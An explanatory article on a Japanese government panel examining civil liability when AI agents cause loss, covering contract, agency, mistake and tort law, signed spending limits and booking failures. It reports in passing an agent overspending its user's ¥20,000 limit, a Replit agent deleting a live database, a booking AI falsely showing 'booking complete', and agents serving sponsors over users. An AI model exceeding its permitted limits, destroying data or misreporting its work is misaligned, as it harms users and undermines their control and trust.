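# Japan's government panel on liability for AI agents

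## The panel, its task and the law it starts from

On 24 November 2026 a Japanese government panel of 12 experts held its first meeting at the Digital Agency in Tokyo, the office that runs the state's digital policy. The members discussed who should be responsible when an AI agent causes loss or harm, and how the victims should get compensation. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal through several steps, such as searching, ordering and paying, without an instruction for each step. Joji Shishido, a professor of law at the University of Tokyo, chairs the panel. Its Japanese name, AI・デジタル改革推進専門調査会, means roughly "expert panel for promoting AI and digital reform".

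The panel began its work because the government expects AI agents to take over everyday errands. *Japan Govt Panel Kicks Off Talks on AI Liability* (Jiji Press, 2026) names shopping and travel bookings as examples, and describes two possible failures, in which an agent buys something its user never meant to buy or fails to cancel a hotel reservation. Present law does not make clear whether the user, the company that offers the service or the company that built the AI would be liable. Akihisa Shiozaki, state minister for digital transformation, told the meeting he hoped for "a social framework that does not create a vacuum of responsibility".

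A vacuum of responsibility is a situation in which harm occurs and nobody is answerable for it. It can arise even when everyone acts in good faith. The user may have given a sensible instruction, the service provider may have explained the service's limits properly, and the developer may have tested the AI as well as anyone could. If all of them took proper care and no contract shifts the loss, the victim bears it. The law already allows this for some accidents between people, but it could become common with agents because often nobody is watching when the mistake happens.

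The Panel's secretariat gave the members a paper on the problem, which the online newspaper Nihon Jiji Shimbun (日本時事新聞) describes at length in *AIが予算超えの注文をしたら誰の責任か 政府の専門調査会が初会合、資格業務の線引きも論点* (2026). Most of the secretariat's questions are about contracts: whether an agent's actions form a contract at all, what effect the contract has, and who is liable under it. The secretariat also wants the Panel to look at relief for victims, and at identity checks and activity logs that would let someone reconstruct what an agent did. Its other topics are deals between two AIs, insurance, accident investigation and the possible use of the Product Liability Act. Many of these questions arise because outsiders can rarely see how an AI reached a decision, so a victim will struggle to show what caused the harm.

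The secretariat decided in advance that final responsibility rests with people. The AI therefore cannot be the responsible party, but this premise leaves open which person pays. The paper does not settle this even for its own example, a shopping agent that spends more than its user allowed. The secretariat also wants the ministries to start "without waiting for concrete services to appear". Companies would then know their potential liability before they launch, but the Panel must reason largely from invented cases, with little experience of how such disputes run in practice.

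The panel's members are legal scholars, practising lawyers and AI company executives. Officials from the Ministry of Justice, the Consumer Affairs Agency and the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) attend as observers. The Ministry of Justice is responsible for the Civil Code and the Consumer Affairs Agency for the Product Liability Act, the two statutes that any reform would most likely affect. A separate expert panel under the Consumer Commission, which advises the government on consumer policy, is studying the same developments from consumers' perspective.

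### The Council and the timetable

The Panel works under the AI・デジタル改革推進会議 (the Council), a body of ministers and outside experts that the cabinet created on 20 October 2026. Chief Cabinet Secretary Minoru Kihara and Toshiharu Furukawa, the minister for AI and digital reform, co-chair the Council, and the Digital Agency is its secretariat. The newspaper's editor, 春夏冬 (2026), in *政府、AI・デジタル改革推進会議を設置 デジタル行財政改革会議は廃止し検討引き継ぎ*, counted 13 ministerial posts on the Council, held by only eight ministers because several hold more than one. Five of the Council's ten experts also belong to the Panel, including Shishido and Emiko Maruyama, a professor at Keio University who specialises in civil and consumer law. The Council sets policy for the whole government, while the Panel examines questions of legal interpretation and technology.

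The Council succeeded a body for digital reform of administration and public finance, which met 14 times between October 2023 and July 2026. At that body's last meeting, on 7 July, Kihara said that Japan's fast-shrinking population meant it had to become a society that makes the fullest use of AI, including in the private sector. He also announced a successor that would handle both AI adoption and regulatory reform, according to the Prime Minister's Office record of the meeting (首相官邸, *デジタル行財政改革会議*, 2026). In a plan submitted the same day, *デジタル行財政改革担当大臣提出資料* (2026), 松本, the minister then responsible, promised an active and fundamental review of the laws and guidelines on developing and using AI.

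The liability question has gone to a body whose purpose is to spread AI, though the cabinet attached the condition that AI be promoted "on the premise of minimising" its risks. A liability rule can serve both aims up to a point, because businesses and consumers hesitate to use agents when they don't know who would bear a loss. Beyond that point, the aims conflict. A rule that makes providers pay for every mistake protects victims well but may keep some services off the market. Making users pay instead costs providers little, but it may discourage people from using the services.

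The Council took up agents at its own first meeting, on 22 October. Furukawa's discussion paper included a measure of how fast agents improve, according to 春夏冬 (2026) in *AI・デジタル改革推進会議が初会合 改革原則や実装計画、年末に中間整理*. The measure is how long a human expert would need to do a task that AI completes with 80% success: about one second in 2019, about one minute in 2023 and about three hours in 2026. The paper proposed that the government clarify how present law applies when an agent makes a contract that goes beyond what its user intended. It also raised the legal treatment of stablecoins, digital tokens with a value tied to a currency, which agents might use to pay without human involvement.

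Maruyama pressed the contract question hardest. 日本時事新聞's *AI改革会議の初会合議事録、有識者9人の発言判明 AIエージェントの契約や自治体の費用負担* (2026) summarises the minutes, in which Maruyama called legal uncertainty about agents and robots an urgent problem. Lawmakers wrote the present rules for humans, and the rules provide no single clear answer on whether an AI's act can stand in for a person's, or whose act it then is. One remedy would be to design agents so that a person confirms every contract or payment. This would tie each transaction to a human decision, which the law can already handle, and would reassure users. But Maruyama also noted that confirmation does not suit transactions that depend on speed. For those, agents need an environment where they can assess contract terms without being deceived, and a second AI should be able to restrain one that runs out of control. The law would still have to settle who bears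 the risk of unexpected behaviour.

That last point is probably the hardest one before the Panel. Having the user confirm an agent's actions makes it clear who is responsible, but it also makes the agent less useful, and people will give each confirmation less attention as they delegate more tasks.

Furukawa announced at the same meeting that the Panel would study these matters intensively. The Panel will work in two stages. By the Council's second meeting, in December 2026, it is to help settle general reform principles and a basic approach to rules that reserve certain work for humans. The secretariat scheduled the Panel's second meeting for 3 December as part of this stage. The work on liability continues through 2027, and the Panel aims to report as early as June. Its conclusions are to feed into the next basic plan for AI, the 2027 plan for digital priorities and the government's plan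 for regulatory reform. Kihara gave the year-end stage priority for the whole Council. 首相官邸's *ＡＩ・デジタル改革推進会議* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office account of the October meeting, lists stronger AI governance among the subjects for the new year.

The draft principles are relevant to liability, though they set no rule on it. They would make AI the default where the authorities have confirmed that it is at least as accurate and safe as a person. Under the draft, users should also know when AI is involved and be able to ask for a human response or redress. If the government follows this course, AI will do more of the work that people do now, and more of the accidents in that work will involve AI.

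Ziegler (2026), in *Japan plant umfassende Gesetzesreformen für den Einsatz künstlicher Intelligenz*, reported on 5 December that the government intends to review more than 16,000 laws, regulations and rules to remove legal obstacles to the use of AI. The Panel's first papers foreshadowed a similarly broad check, in which all ministries would look for rules that unreasonably require a human. An earlier campaign against "analogue" rules, such as requirements to inspect something by eye or to keep a person on site, had already made about 99% of the necessary changes at national level, by the secretariat's count. The new review therefore most likely belongs with the Panel's work on human-only rules. Removing such a rule allows an AI to do a job but does not settle who is liable if it does the job badly.

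### Work reserved for licensed people

The Panel's other task concerns those human-only rules, the best-known of which reserve work for licensed professions such as lawyers and tax accountants. The secretariat sorted reserved work into seven functions, from drafting documents to physical labour, and treated whether AI may do the work as depending partly on who uses it. In 日本時事新聞's example, a tax accountant who drafts a return with AI starts from a different position than an unlicensed company that sells the public a replacement for a tax accountant. Even if the customer operates the service, that may count as the provider's act, depending on how the service works. The model for deciding what is allowed is a guideline that the Ministry of Justice issued on 21 August 2026 on Article 72 of the Attorney Act, which forbids non-lawyers to handle legal cases for pay as a business. For services to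 businesses, the ministry looks at whether the provider designed the service for matters in which a dispute has broken out or is almost unavoidable. Help with drafting and reviewing contracts generally falls outside the ban if the service has no special functions for disputes and the provider guards against misuse, while a service that writes court filings or settlement agreements may well fall inside it. Other professions may get similar guidelines. The Japan Innovation Party has asked for them by the end of 2026, and the separate Regulatory Reform Promotion Council is examining AI in licensed work for a report due around May 2027, as 日本時事新聞's *規制改革推進会議、5WGで審議開始 AIの士業活用や自動運転、答申は27年5月めど* (2026) reported. The point about the provider's act does not automatically apply to compensation, because Article 72 governs who may do a job, while a court awarding damages has to ask who broke a promise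 or failed to take care.

### Penalties under the AI Act

The government also plans to add penalties to the AI Act, but these would not compensate victims. Someone whose money an agent wasted would still have to bring their own claim. The Diet, Japan's parliament, passed the act on 28 May 2025, mainly to promote AI. Its measures include research support, investigation, guidance and advice, according to 内閣府's *人工知能戦略専門調査会における検討状況について* (2025), a Cabinet Office summary. A working group now considers these powers too weak, partly because some companies refused to cooperate with a government investigation. Its draft of 18 November 2026, described in 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る 海外事業者も対象* (2026), would require providers of highly capable AI to take safety measures and report serious harm. It covers AI that people could misuse for cyberattacks or for terrorism with chemical, biological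 or nuclear weapons, and AI whose unexpected behaviour could cause serious social disorder. It also covers foreign companies if people in Japan use their AI to a certain extent. Companies would be penalised only for ignoring a duty to report or a government order, and the draft did not set the amounts or the level of capability at which the law would apply. On 27 November, the government's AI strategy panel outlined a bill with a duty to prevent cyberattacks, Jiji Press (2026) reported in *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties*. Many providers of shopping or booking agents may escape the new duties, because the working group was wary of imposing them on companies that merely build someone else's AI into a service.

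### The parties and the grounds for a claim

A claim for compensation must be made against a person or company, and an AI product usually involves several. The developer builds the AI, and the provider offers it as a service. These may be the same company, or they may be on different continents. The user gives the agent its instructions. The seller, such as a shop or hotel, is the other party to a purchase or booking and may not know that it is dealing with software. A third party is someone harmed by an AI who neither supplied nor used it, such as a pedestrian hit by a delivery robot.

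In Japanese law, only human beings and legal persons, such as companies, can hold rights or duties, so an AI cannot own money, become a party to a contract or pay damages. The Civil Code has detailed rules for representatives who make contracts on another's behalf. These include apparent authority, under which a person may be bound by a representative who exceeded their powers if the other side had good reason to believe they were authorised. An AI agent that shops for its user does something very similar to what a human representative does, but the rules presuppose that the representative is a person. The Panel has to work out, among other things, how far they apply to software.

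The legal grounds a victim can use depend first on whether the two sides have a contract. Under Article 415 of the Civil Code, a party that fails to do what it promised in a contract owes damages, unless the failure came from a cause for which it cannot fairly be held responsible. Users normally have a contract with their provider, so a dispute between them begins with its terms, specifically what the provider promised the agent would do and what it warned the user about. Two companies that sell equally good agents may owe quite different sums after the same mistake because one promised more.

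Tort liability is the duty to compensate for wrongful harm even where no contract exists. Japan's main tort rule, Article 709 of the Civil Code, requires anyone who intentionally or negligently infringes another's rights or legally protected interests to compensate for the resulting damage. Third parties usually have to rely on this rule because, like someone injured by a robot in the street, they have no contract with the developer or owner. The claimant must prove the harm, the fault and the causal link between them.

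People rarely cause accidents on purpose, so most tort cases are about negligence, which means failing to take due care to avoid foreseeable harm. A court asks what a person or company in the defendant's position should have foreseen, and then what they should have done about it. AI makes both questions harder to answer. A developer may know that its system makes some mistakes in every thousand tasks but not which tasks it will get wrong, and it is debatable whether foreseeing errors in general counts as foreseeing the one that caused the harm. The user may have had no chance to notice a problem before the agent acted.

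Under the Product Liability Act of 1994, a manufacturer must compensate for injury or damage caused by a defect in its product. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are ordinarily entitled to expect of it. The victim does not have to prove negligence, but must still prove the defect and the causal link, which is hard when the defect lies somewhere in the behaviour of an AI model. The Act also covers only movable things that someone has made or processed. That includes a robot and the software inside it, but not software that customers use over the internet, which is the form most AI agents take.

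### The METI Guidance

METI's guidance on civil liability, published on 9 April 2026, is the most detailed official reading of these rules for AI. It follows a common practice in Japanese AI policy, where a ministry explains how existing law applies to a new technology before anyone asks the Diet to change it. The Ministry of Justice did the same in August 2023 for AI services that draft and review contracts. It returned to the subject three years later because generative AI had led to services whose legal position was not settled by the first explanation. The working group on the AI Act wants to keep this approach for most risks and add legal duties only where existing laws are inadequate.

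METI's readings of the Civil Code do not bind the courts, and a judge may reach a different result on the same facts. Companies can still use the METI Guidance when they design services, write contracts and decide how much checking to ask of their staff, and a judge deciding what a careful company would have done may find its reasoning persuasive. But if a court rejects that reasoning, a company that relied on it may have to pay damages.

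Much of its reasoning depends on what a person does between the AI's output and the harm. "Assistive/supportive" AI produces output that a person is meant to judge before acting, while "dependable/substitutive" AI replaces that person's judgment or action. The distinction affects where the duty of care falls. With assistive AI, the search for fault starts with the person who made the final decision, whereas with substitutive AI it shifts to whoever chose, set up and monitored the system.

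The METI Guidance, however, deals mainly with tort claims by third parties and treats agents only in a supplementary discussion. It therefore covers the pedestrian's case better than the shopper's. When an agent orders the wrong thing, the seller usually wants the price and the user wants to get out of the purchase. That dispute need not involve negligence, but both sides need to know whether there is a contract and whom it binds.

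## A shopping agent that spends more than it was told

In the secretariat's example, C, the user, asks a shopping agent to buy one pair of earphones for at most ¥20,000 and gives it the power to pay. B provides the agent, and A developed the function that places its orders. The agent orders a ¥50,000 pair from D, a shop, and D accepts the order.

In its paper, the Panel asks whether C and D now have a contract of sale. It also gives examples, listed by 日本時事新聞, of what A, B and C should do: A should design and develop the ordering function properly, B should explain the service and design it well, and C should manage IDs and permissions and check individual transactions. How far these duties go depends on the contracts and circumstances, and the Panel does not decide who pays.

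The duties would help a court find out who was careless, but D's claim to the price does not depend on carelessness. If there is a contract, C owes ¥50,000 even if A, B and C all fulfilled their duties. The paper's examples also include no duty for D, the shop, although what D knew or could have known matters on almost every legal route below. C's duty to check individual transactions is also hard to reconcile with letting the agent pay without asking.

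C cannot get the ¥50,000 pair for ¥20,000. If the sale stands, C pays ¥30,000 more than planned for better earphones than C wanted. If the sale is undone, C returns the earphones and gets the money back, but someone has to cover the postage, the payment fees and the lower value of an opened box. Whoever bears the loss may then try to recover it from B or A. C's claim against B depends on the contract between them and does not affect D's position.

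### The agent as the user's tool

The simplest approach treats the agent like a web browser. Any order it sends is C's, because C chose the tool and connected it to a means of payment. Japanese contract law starts from what the parties outwardly declared. D received and accepted an order for a ¥50,000 pair, so the sale is valid and C bears the extra cost.

This approach spares D from investigating what C privately told the agent. It also fits the general position that an AI's acts must be attributed to some person or company. Matsushita (2026), in *AIエージェントの実用化に向けた論点の整理*, a paper for the Japanese digital policy foundation JIPDEC, cites a 2024 Canadian decision against Air Canada. The airline's chatbot had promised a customer a discount, and the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. The tribunal rejected this and held the airline responsible. But Air Canada had put the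 chatbot on its own website to serve its customers. C uses a product that other companies built and has much less control over it, so the decision is weak support for making a consumer pay.

The comparison is imperfect because a browser sends what its user typed, whereas the agent picked a product that C never saw. METI addresses a simpler version of this problem, orders placed through voice-controlled AI speakers, in its guidelines on electronic commerce, *電子商取引及び情報財取引等に関する準則* (2025). The guidelines apply existing law to online sales but leave final decisions to the courts. If the speaker mistakes a voice on television for an order, its owner has declared no intention to buy, so there is no contract. If the owner misspeaks and orders the wrong thing, there is a contract, but the owner may be able to cancel it for mistake.

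The ¥50,000 order falls between these two cases. C wanted to buy earphones and said so accurately, and the agent may have interpreted every word correctly before it exceeded the limit. The order resembles the television voice because C never asked for anything at this price, and under that comparison D has no contract. But C also started the purchase and gave the agent the means to complete it, which makes the order resemble the slip of the tongue. The second comparison is probably better, because C deliberately set up a system for placing orders with shops, while the speaker's owner was only watching television. Under that comparison, C would have a contract and possibly a right to cancel it.

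### The agent as a representative

If C had sent a friend to buy the earphones, the Civil Code's detailed rules on representation would apply. Under Article 99, a contract binds the principal directly if the representative makes it in the principal's name and within the representative's powers. A ¥50,000 purchase would exceed the friend's powers, so under Article 113 it would not bind C unless C approved it afterwards. Under Article 110, which covers apparent authority, C would still have to pay if D had good reason to believe that the friend was allowed to spend that much.

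Software is not a representative in this sense. Matsushita points out that neither Article 99 nor a representative's duty of care applies to it directly, so a court would have to apply these rules by analogy. The analogy is good in one respect, because C gave the agent a limited power to buy, the agent exceeded it, and the court would have to choose between C and the shop that relied on that power.

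D would probably win on this route, and C would have to pay the ¥50,000. Many agents today work with their user's own password or a browser session the user has already logged in to. 小林啓倫 (2026), in *「AIが勝手にやった」は通用しない？*, an article on agents' identity and powers, notes that the system's records then show only that the user acted. D may not know that an agent was involved. In 1969 Japan's Supreme Court applied Article 110 by analogy to a human representative who had acted in the principal's own name, where the other side had good reason to believe that it was dealing with the principal in person. A shop has little reason to doubt an order for one pair of earphones from a customer's usual account to the usual address, but it would have more reason to doubt an order for 40 pairs to an unknown address.

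If D had reason to doubt the order, the sale does not bind C, and D has to refund the money, take the earphones back and absorb its costs. Article 117 would let D demand either performance or damages from a human representative who lacked authority, unless D knew or, in most cases, should have known of the lack of authority. An AI can't owe anything, so D can't bring this claim against it. A slightly careless shop might have no claim against a human either. But personal liability also gives human representatives a strong reason to stay within their powers, and nothing in the Code puts similar pressure on software or the company behind it.

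A court could fill the gap by treating B as C's representative and the AI as B's tool. B would then be liable to D for orders beyond C's limit. This has an advantage, because B is a company that can insure itself and improve its product. However, B will argue that it sold C software and never agreed to represent anyone, and its terms of service will most likely support that argument. The Panel could propose such liability as a new rule, but it is hard to establish by interpreting existing law alone.

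### Cancellation for mistake

Even if a contract exists, C may be able to cancel it under Article 95 of the Civil Code. The article covers a person who declares something they did not intend, such as a buyer who types 11 instead of 1. It also covers a person who was wrong about a fact on which they based the deal, but only if they had indicated that basis to the other side. In both cases the mistake must be important, judged by the purpose of the deal and common sense in business. A price two and a half times the user's limit should meet that test.

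It is less clear which kind of mistake C made. Lawyers have traditionally held that when a messenger garbles a message, the sender's declaration doesn't match the sender's intention. Germany's Federal Court of Justice reached a similar result for software in 2005, when it let an online seller cancel a sale because a faulty data transfer had changed the price from €2,650 to €245. By this reasoning, C can cancel because C intended to spend at most ¥20,000 and the order stated ¥50,000.

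But the agent searched, compared and chose, rather than garbling a message. Arguably, C's real declaration was "I will buy what my agent selects", which is what happened. In that case, C was wrong only about how reliable the agent was. Because D never learned that C was counting on that reliability, C could not cancel and would bear the excess. Legal scholars have not settled the point. Yutaka Usui, a law professor at Ritsumeikan University who worked through German teaching cases on contracts made by computers and AI, found much less writing to build on than for accidents with self-driving cars.

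The answer should probably depend on the instruction. C set a ceiling and let the agent choose only below it, so an order above the ceiling does not reflect C's intention. If C had asked for "good earphones, not too expensive", C would have delegated the choice of price too. C might then be disappointed with a ¥50,000 pair, but would still be bound by the order.

Under the third paragraph of Article 95, people also cannot cancel if they were grossly negligent, unless the other side shared their mistake, knew of it or was itself grossly negligent in missing it. Using a shopping agent as its provider advertises can hardly be gross negligence, but leaving it switched on after it had twice ignored a budget might be. D would raise this defence, and the agent's activity log would be important evidence because it may be the only record of C's instruction. D also has reason to fear abuse, since a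 customer who regrets an expensive purchase could blame an agent and claim afterwards to have set a lower limit.

If C cancels, the law treats the contract as void from the start and both sides return what they received. D gives back ¥50,000 and loses the sale and its original delivery costs. C sends back the earphones and probably pays the return postage, since the Civil Code normally makes the person who owes an obligation pay the cost of performing it. For this purchase, C may find it easier to use the Act on Specified Commercial Transactions, which lets mail-order buyers return goods within eight days at their own expense unless the shop has announced a different returns policy.

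### A confirmation screen that an agent clicks

Japan has already changed the law of mistake once for online shopping. According to METI's article-by-article commentary of December 2001, electronic commerce had brought new ways of making contracts, and problems that the Civil Code's basic rules could not solve alone. The Diet responded with the Electronic Consumer Contract Act (2001), which makes an exception to the Code for particular mistakes by consumers.

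Article 3 of the Act lets a consumer cancel an order they sent unintentionally, or one that differs from what they intended, even if they were grossly negligent. The consumer loses this protection if the shop asked them on screen to confirm the order, or if they declared that no confirmation was necessary. The shop can then object to the cancellation on the ground of gross negligence. This is one reason online shops show a final page with the goods and the price.

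Whether the Act covers C's order depends on how the agent bought the earphones. The Act applies to contracts made through a computer screen, when the consumer sends the order by following steps that the business displays there. It may just cover an order that the agent places by operating the shop's website in C's browser, but it does not cover one sent directly from one computer system to another, because there is no screen.

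Suppose the agent used the website and clicked yes on a page that read "Confirm purchase for ¥50,000?" Read literally, the Act protects D, which displayed the page and received a confirmation. But the page exists so that a person can notice an error, and no person looked at it. A 2022 guideline on order screens under the mail-order sales law, *通信販売の申込み段階における表示についてのガイドライン*, similarly describes the final screen as letting the consumer check the order one last time. The same law lets consumers cancel if certain misleading displays deceived them, which raises the same problem when only software read the page.

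METI has taken a strict view of the other exception, which applies when the consumer waives confirmation. In a consultation on the e-commerce guidelines, someone proposed that choosing a one-click button over an ordinary order button next to it should count as a waiver. METI did not accept this as a general rule. It said that consumers must make clear, actively and by their own judgment, that they need no confirmation, and that whether they did depends on the case. If an agent picks the one-click button, that choice is not C's own judgment. A clear choice by C when setting up the agent would be better evidence, but C would have communicated it to B, perhaps months before D was involved.

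The agent's click therefore gives D fairly weak protection. Even on the reading most favourable to D, the confirmation page only restores the ordinary rule that grossly negligent buyers cannot cancel, and D would still have to show that C was grossly negligent. If C merely used the service as intended, C can cancel for mistake with or without a confirmation page, and the parties bear the costs of undoing the sale as before.

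### The United Nations' rule for unexpected orders

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) has drafted rules for this kind of situation. Its Model Law on Automated Contracting, adopted in July 2024, is a template that has legal force only in countries that enact it. It covers contracts made by software, including AI. Under the model law, who is treated as having placed an order is a separate question from whether the other side may rely on it.

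On the first question, the Model Law lets the parties agree on a procedure for attributing an automated system's actions. Without such an agreement, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose. C used the agent to shop, so the earphone purchase is attributed to C. This is the same result as under the tool approach, but without the fiction that C decided on this particular pair.

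On the second question, D may not rely on the agent's action if, in light of all the circumstances, C could not reasonably have expected it and D knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that C did not expect it. The first condition looks easy for C to meet, given the ¥20,000 limit, though a clear warning from the provider that its agent sometimes overspends would weaken C's case. The second is harder to meet because D cannot tell C's budget from a single order at the shop's normal price, so C pays the ¥50,000.

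Apparent authority would usually lead to the same outcome, but its default is the opposite. Under Article 110, the order does not bind C unless D had good reason to trust it, whereas the Model Law attributes the order to C unless D had reason to distrust it. The difference matters when there is little evidence, as will often be the case for a purchase that no person watched. The Model Law is also less generous to C than Article 95, which allows cancellation even against a shop that could not have known of the mistake, as long as the buyer was not grossly negligent. Rules designed for trade between businesses can reasonably favour certainty, but Japan would have to decide whether it wants the same for a consumer using a new app.

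### Human confirmation before payment

Most of these difficulties would disappear if C had to approve the purchase. The agent would show C the earphones and the price before ordering, and C would refuse. If C approved by accident, the order would still be a human declaration, so the ordinary rules on mistake would apply directly, not by analogy. Emiko Maruyama argued for confirmation at the Council's October meeting because it links the order to a human decision.

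The confirmation has to come from C. For the reasons above, a page on D's website is not enough if the agent can click through it. B would have to build the step into its own service, at a point where the agent cannot continue without C. This would also make B's duty to design the service well more concrete, and it would enable C to carry out the duty to check individual transactions.

Maruyama objected to relying on confirmation everywhere because it is too slow. If C wants a concert ticket that sells out in seconds, or earphones at a price that lasts a minute, an agent that waits for C to look at a phone is useless. She wanted a way to record what agents do, in addition to safeguards against deceived or runaway agents, and urged quick work on both the legal and the technical side, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI改革会議の初会合議事録、有識者9人の発言判明* (2026).

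Another objection applies even when there is plenty of time. Matsushita describes automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated recommendation too much and stop checking it. He also cites the "moral crumple zone", a term from a 2019 paper by M. C. Elish for an arrangement in which a person formally takes responsibility for an automated system but has little real chance to intervene. A user who gets 30 requests a day will approve most of them by habit. The approval will still count in law as a human decision, and C will bear the ¥30,000 with a weaker case for cancelling than if the agent had never asked.

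This suggests that the agent should ask rarely and only when it matters. Singapore's framework for AI agents, published in January 2026, recommends human approval at important checkpoints but, as Matsushita notes, does not specify which ones. For shopping, the user's own spending limit is an obvious candidate. The agent would buy freely up to ¥20,000 and need approval to spend more. In the Panel's example, however, the agent already had that limit and ignored it, so the limit needs to be enforced somewhere the agent cannot override it.

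### A spending limit that the shop can read

An agent can act against an instruction in a chat window, but it can't take an action that its permissions rule out. 小林啓倫 illustrates the difference with an accident in July 2025, when an agent made by the software company Replit deleted data from a customer's live database. A record of which agent was responsible would not have saved the data. It would have been safer to deny the agent permission to delete data than to tell it not to.

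His article describes two things an agent should carry. The first is its own identity, like an employee's pass, which shows who owns the agent and who is responsible for it. The second is a limited authority, like a written power of attorney. In his example, an employee sends an agent to book a business trip. The agent may spend up to ¥50,000 on the flight and use the company's card for this booking only. Its authority expires two hours after the booking is complete, and a person must approve anything outside these terms. The agent can do only what the user's own powers, the maximum set for that agent, and the permission for this task all allow. A technical standard, OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, already distinguishes the person whose authority is being used from the system using it.

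C could enter the terms for the earphones in an app: one pair, at most ¥20,000 including delivery, one purchase, valid until midnight. C's phone would turn these into a short file that other computers can read and sign it with a secret digital key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and any change to the file, such as a higher limit, makes the check fail. The agent would send D the file with the order and its own signature. D's system would check both signatures and the expiry time, compare the price with the limit, and reject the ¥50,000 order before a sale takes place. C's bank or card company could make the same comparison before releasing the money, which helps if D's system is badly built. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, uses signed "mandates" of this kind.

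A valid signature would prove to D that someone with C's key approved these terms for this agent and that nobody has altered them since. It would not prove that C held the phone at the time, that C understood the terms, or that the agent had not already spent the ¥20,000 at another shop. To rule out earlier spending, someone, most naturally the bank, would have to keep a running record. A price limit also does not prevent a bad choice below it. If the agent buys an ugly pair for ¥18,000, the signed file helps D, because C plainly authorised a purchase at that price.

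D would also need a reason to believe that the key belongs to C. Matsushita sees this as an unsolved problem for systems in which anyone can issue digital credentials, because a provider that vouches for its own agent proves little. He suggests looking at e-seals, which show that data came from a particular organisation and that nobody has changed it. In Japan, accredited bodies issue them under a government scheme, but only to organisations. An e-seal could therefore show that an order came through B's service, but C's consent would need a separate signature. Matsushita also worries about privacy, and that updates to the AI model may make an old certificate of the agent's abilities unreliable. Updates are less of a problem for a spending limit, since it records what C allows rather than how good the agent is.

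A readable limit would have a considerable legal effect because it changes what D knows. The table shows what happens to the ¥50,000 order under each route, assuming D accepts the order.

| Legal route | D cannot see the limit | D receives the signed limit |
|---|---|---|
| Agent as C's tool | The sale is valid and C bears the ¥30,000 excess | The order contradicts its own terms, so there is arguably no sale; D bears most of the cost of undoing it |
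| Apparent authority (Article 110) | C probably bears the excess | D has no good reason to trust the order; D bears most of the cost |
| Mistake (Article 95) | C can probably cancel unless grossly negligent; both bear some cost | C can probably cancel even if grossly negligent; both bear some cost |
| UNCITRAL Model Law | C bears the excess | D cannot rely on the order and bears most of the cost |

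The second column depends on whether D's system can read such a file. As long as few shops have a system that can, a court would hesitate to blame D for ignoring a document its software did not recognise. A short statute could remove that doubt, much as the 2001 Act did for confirmation pages. It could allow a shop to rely on any order within a signed limit and bar it from enforcing an order above that limit. Shops would then have a reason to install the check, and users would have a reason to set limits. C would still bear the risk of having set no limit, which seems fair once setting one is easy.

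### When the shop also uses an agent

D may also use AI to set prices and answer buyers. Then nobody on either side knows about the sale when it happens, which makes it harder to apply rules that depend on what a person knew or believed. If D's software received C's limit, it makes sense to treat D as knowing it. Otherwise a shop could improve its legal position by keeping its employees from reading orders. The cabinet's December 2025 basic plan for AI already committed the government to studying an economy in which agents trade with each other.

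A signed limit reveals to the shop's pricing software the most C is willing to pay, so a pair that normally costs ¥15,000 might be priced at ¥19,900. It would be safer for the bank to hold the limit and tell D only whether a given price was acceptable, although a shop allowed to ask repeatedly could still work out the limit.

The buyer's agent may not act entirely in the buyer's interest either. 日本時事新聞's *「AI対AI」時代の消費者保護* (2026) reported that Akira Tokutsu, a professor at Hitotsubashi University, raised this at the Consumer Commission's expert panel on 5 November 2026. Consumers may use their own AI to counter a seller's AI, but the company that provides the consumer's agent, or its sponsors, may have interests that differ from the consumer's. If D paid B to have its products recommended, the ¥50,000 order might not be a malfunction, and D would find it harder to claim that it had innocently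 accepted an order.

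## A booking agent that fails its user

*Japan Govt Panel Kicks Off Talks on AI Liability* reports the other example from the Panel's launch, in which an AI agent fails to cancel a hotel reservation. The hotel never learns that the guest isn't coming, so the reservation stands and the hotel can charge for the room. The rules on mistake that might help the buyer of the ¥50,000 earphones don't help here, because they undo a mistaken order and this agent sent nothing. The user has to pay the hotel and can only try to recover the money from the agent's provider.

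Similar failures have already happened in Japan. In slides for the Consumer Commission in November 2025, Fumiko Kudo, a specially appointed associate professor at Osaka University, described a service that books restaurants by telephone. The user enters the restaurant, time and number of guests in an app, and a voice AI calls during opening hours. The service is convenient, particularly for people with impaired hearing, but in some reported cases the app displayed "booking complete" when the restaurant knew nothing about the booking and turned the guests away on the day. The app also listed some restaurants without their consent, often with wrong information, and sudden calls from an AI confused the staff. A booking can therefore fail for reasons partly outside the AI, and a provider will point to them when a user asks for compensation.

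### What the provider owes

METI's *Guidance on the Interpretation and Application of Civil Liability* (2026) gives little direct help with this dispute. The ministry's study group mostly left aside cases in which an AI fails to perform as agreed with its user, because the answer depends on each contract. The user therefore has to start from Article 415 of the Civil Code, the rule on breach of contract, and show that the provider had an obligation, did not meet it and thereby caused the loss. The provider must then prove that it was not responsible for the failure, in light of the contract and common sense in business.

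How hard it is for the user to prove a breach depends on what the provider promised. If it promised that the booking would be cancelled, the hotel's bill is nearly all the proof the user needs. If it promised only to try with proper care, a missed cancellation is not in itself a breach, and the user must show that the provider was careless, for example that it never made the agent check for the hotel's confirmation. The evidence for that is in the provider's systems. METI expects the same problem in AI lawsuits generally, and notes that a company ordered to produce documents may object that they contain trade secrets.

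The closest contract in the Civil Code is probably mandate, in which one party entrusts another with a legal act, such as ending a contract. Article 644 requires the person entrusted to act with the care of a good manager. This applies even to unpaid work, so a provider could not avoid the duty by offering its agent for free. Article 645 adds a duty to report on the task when asked and after it ends. This second duty may matter more to the hotel guest, who could telephone the hotel if they knew the cancellation had failed but has no reason to while the app displays "cancelled".

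A provider will reply that it only supplies software and that the user cancels the booking. This argument is stronger if the program fills in a form on the user's screen than if the service finds the booking, logs in to the hotel's website and sends the cancellation from the provider's own servers. A court would probably ask how much of the task the provider took over and treat the second arrangement as close to a mandate.

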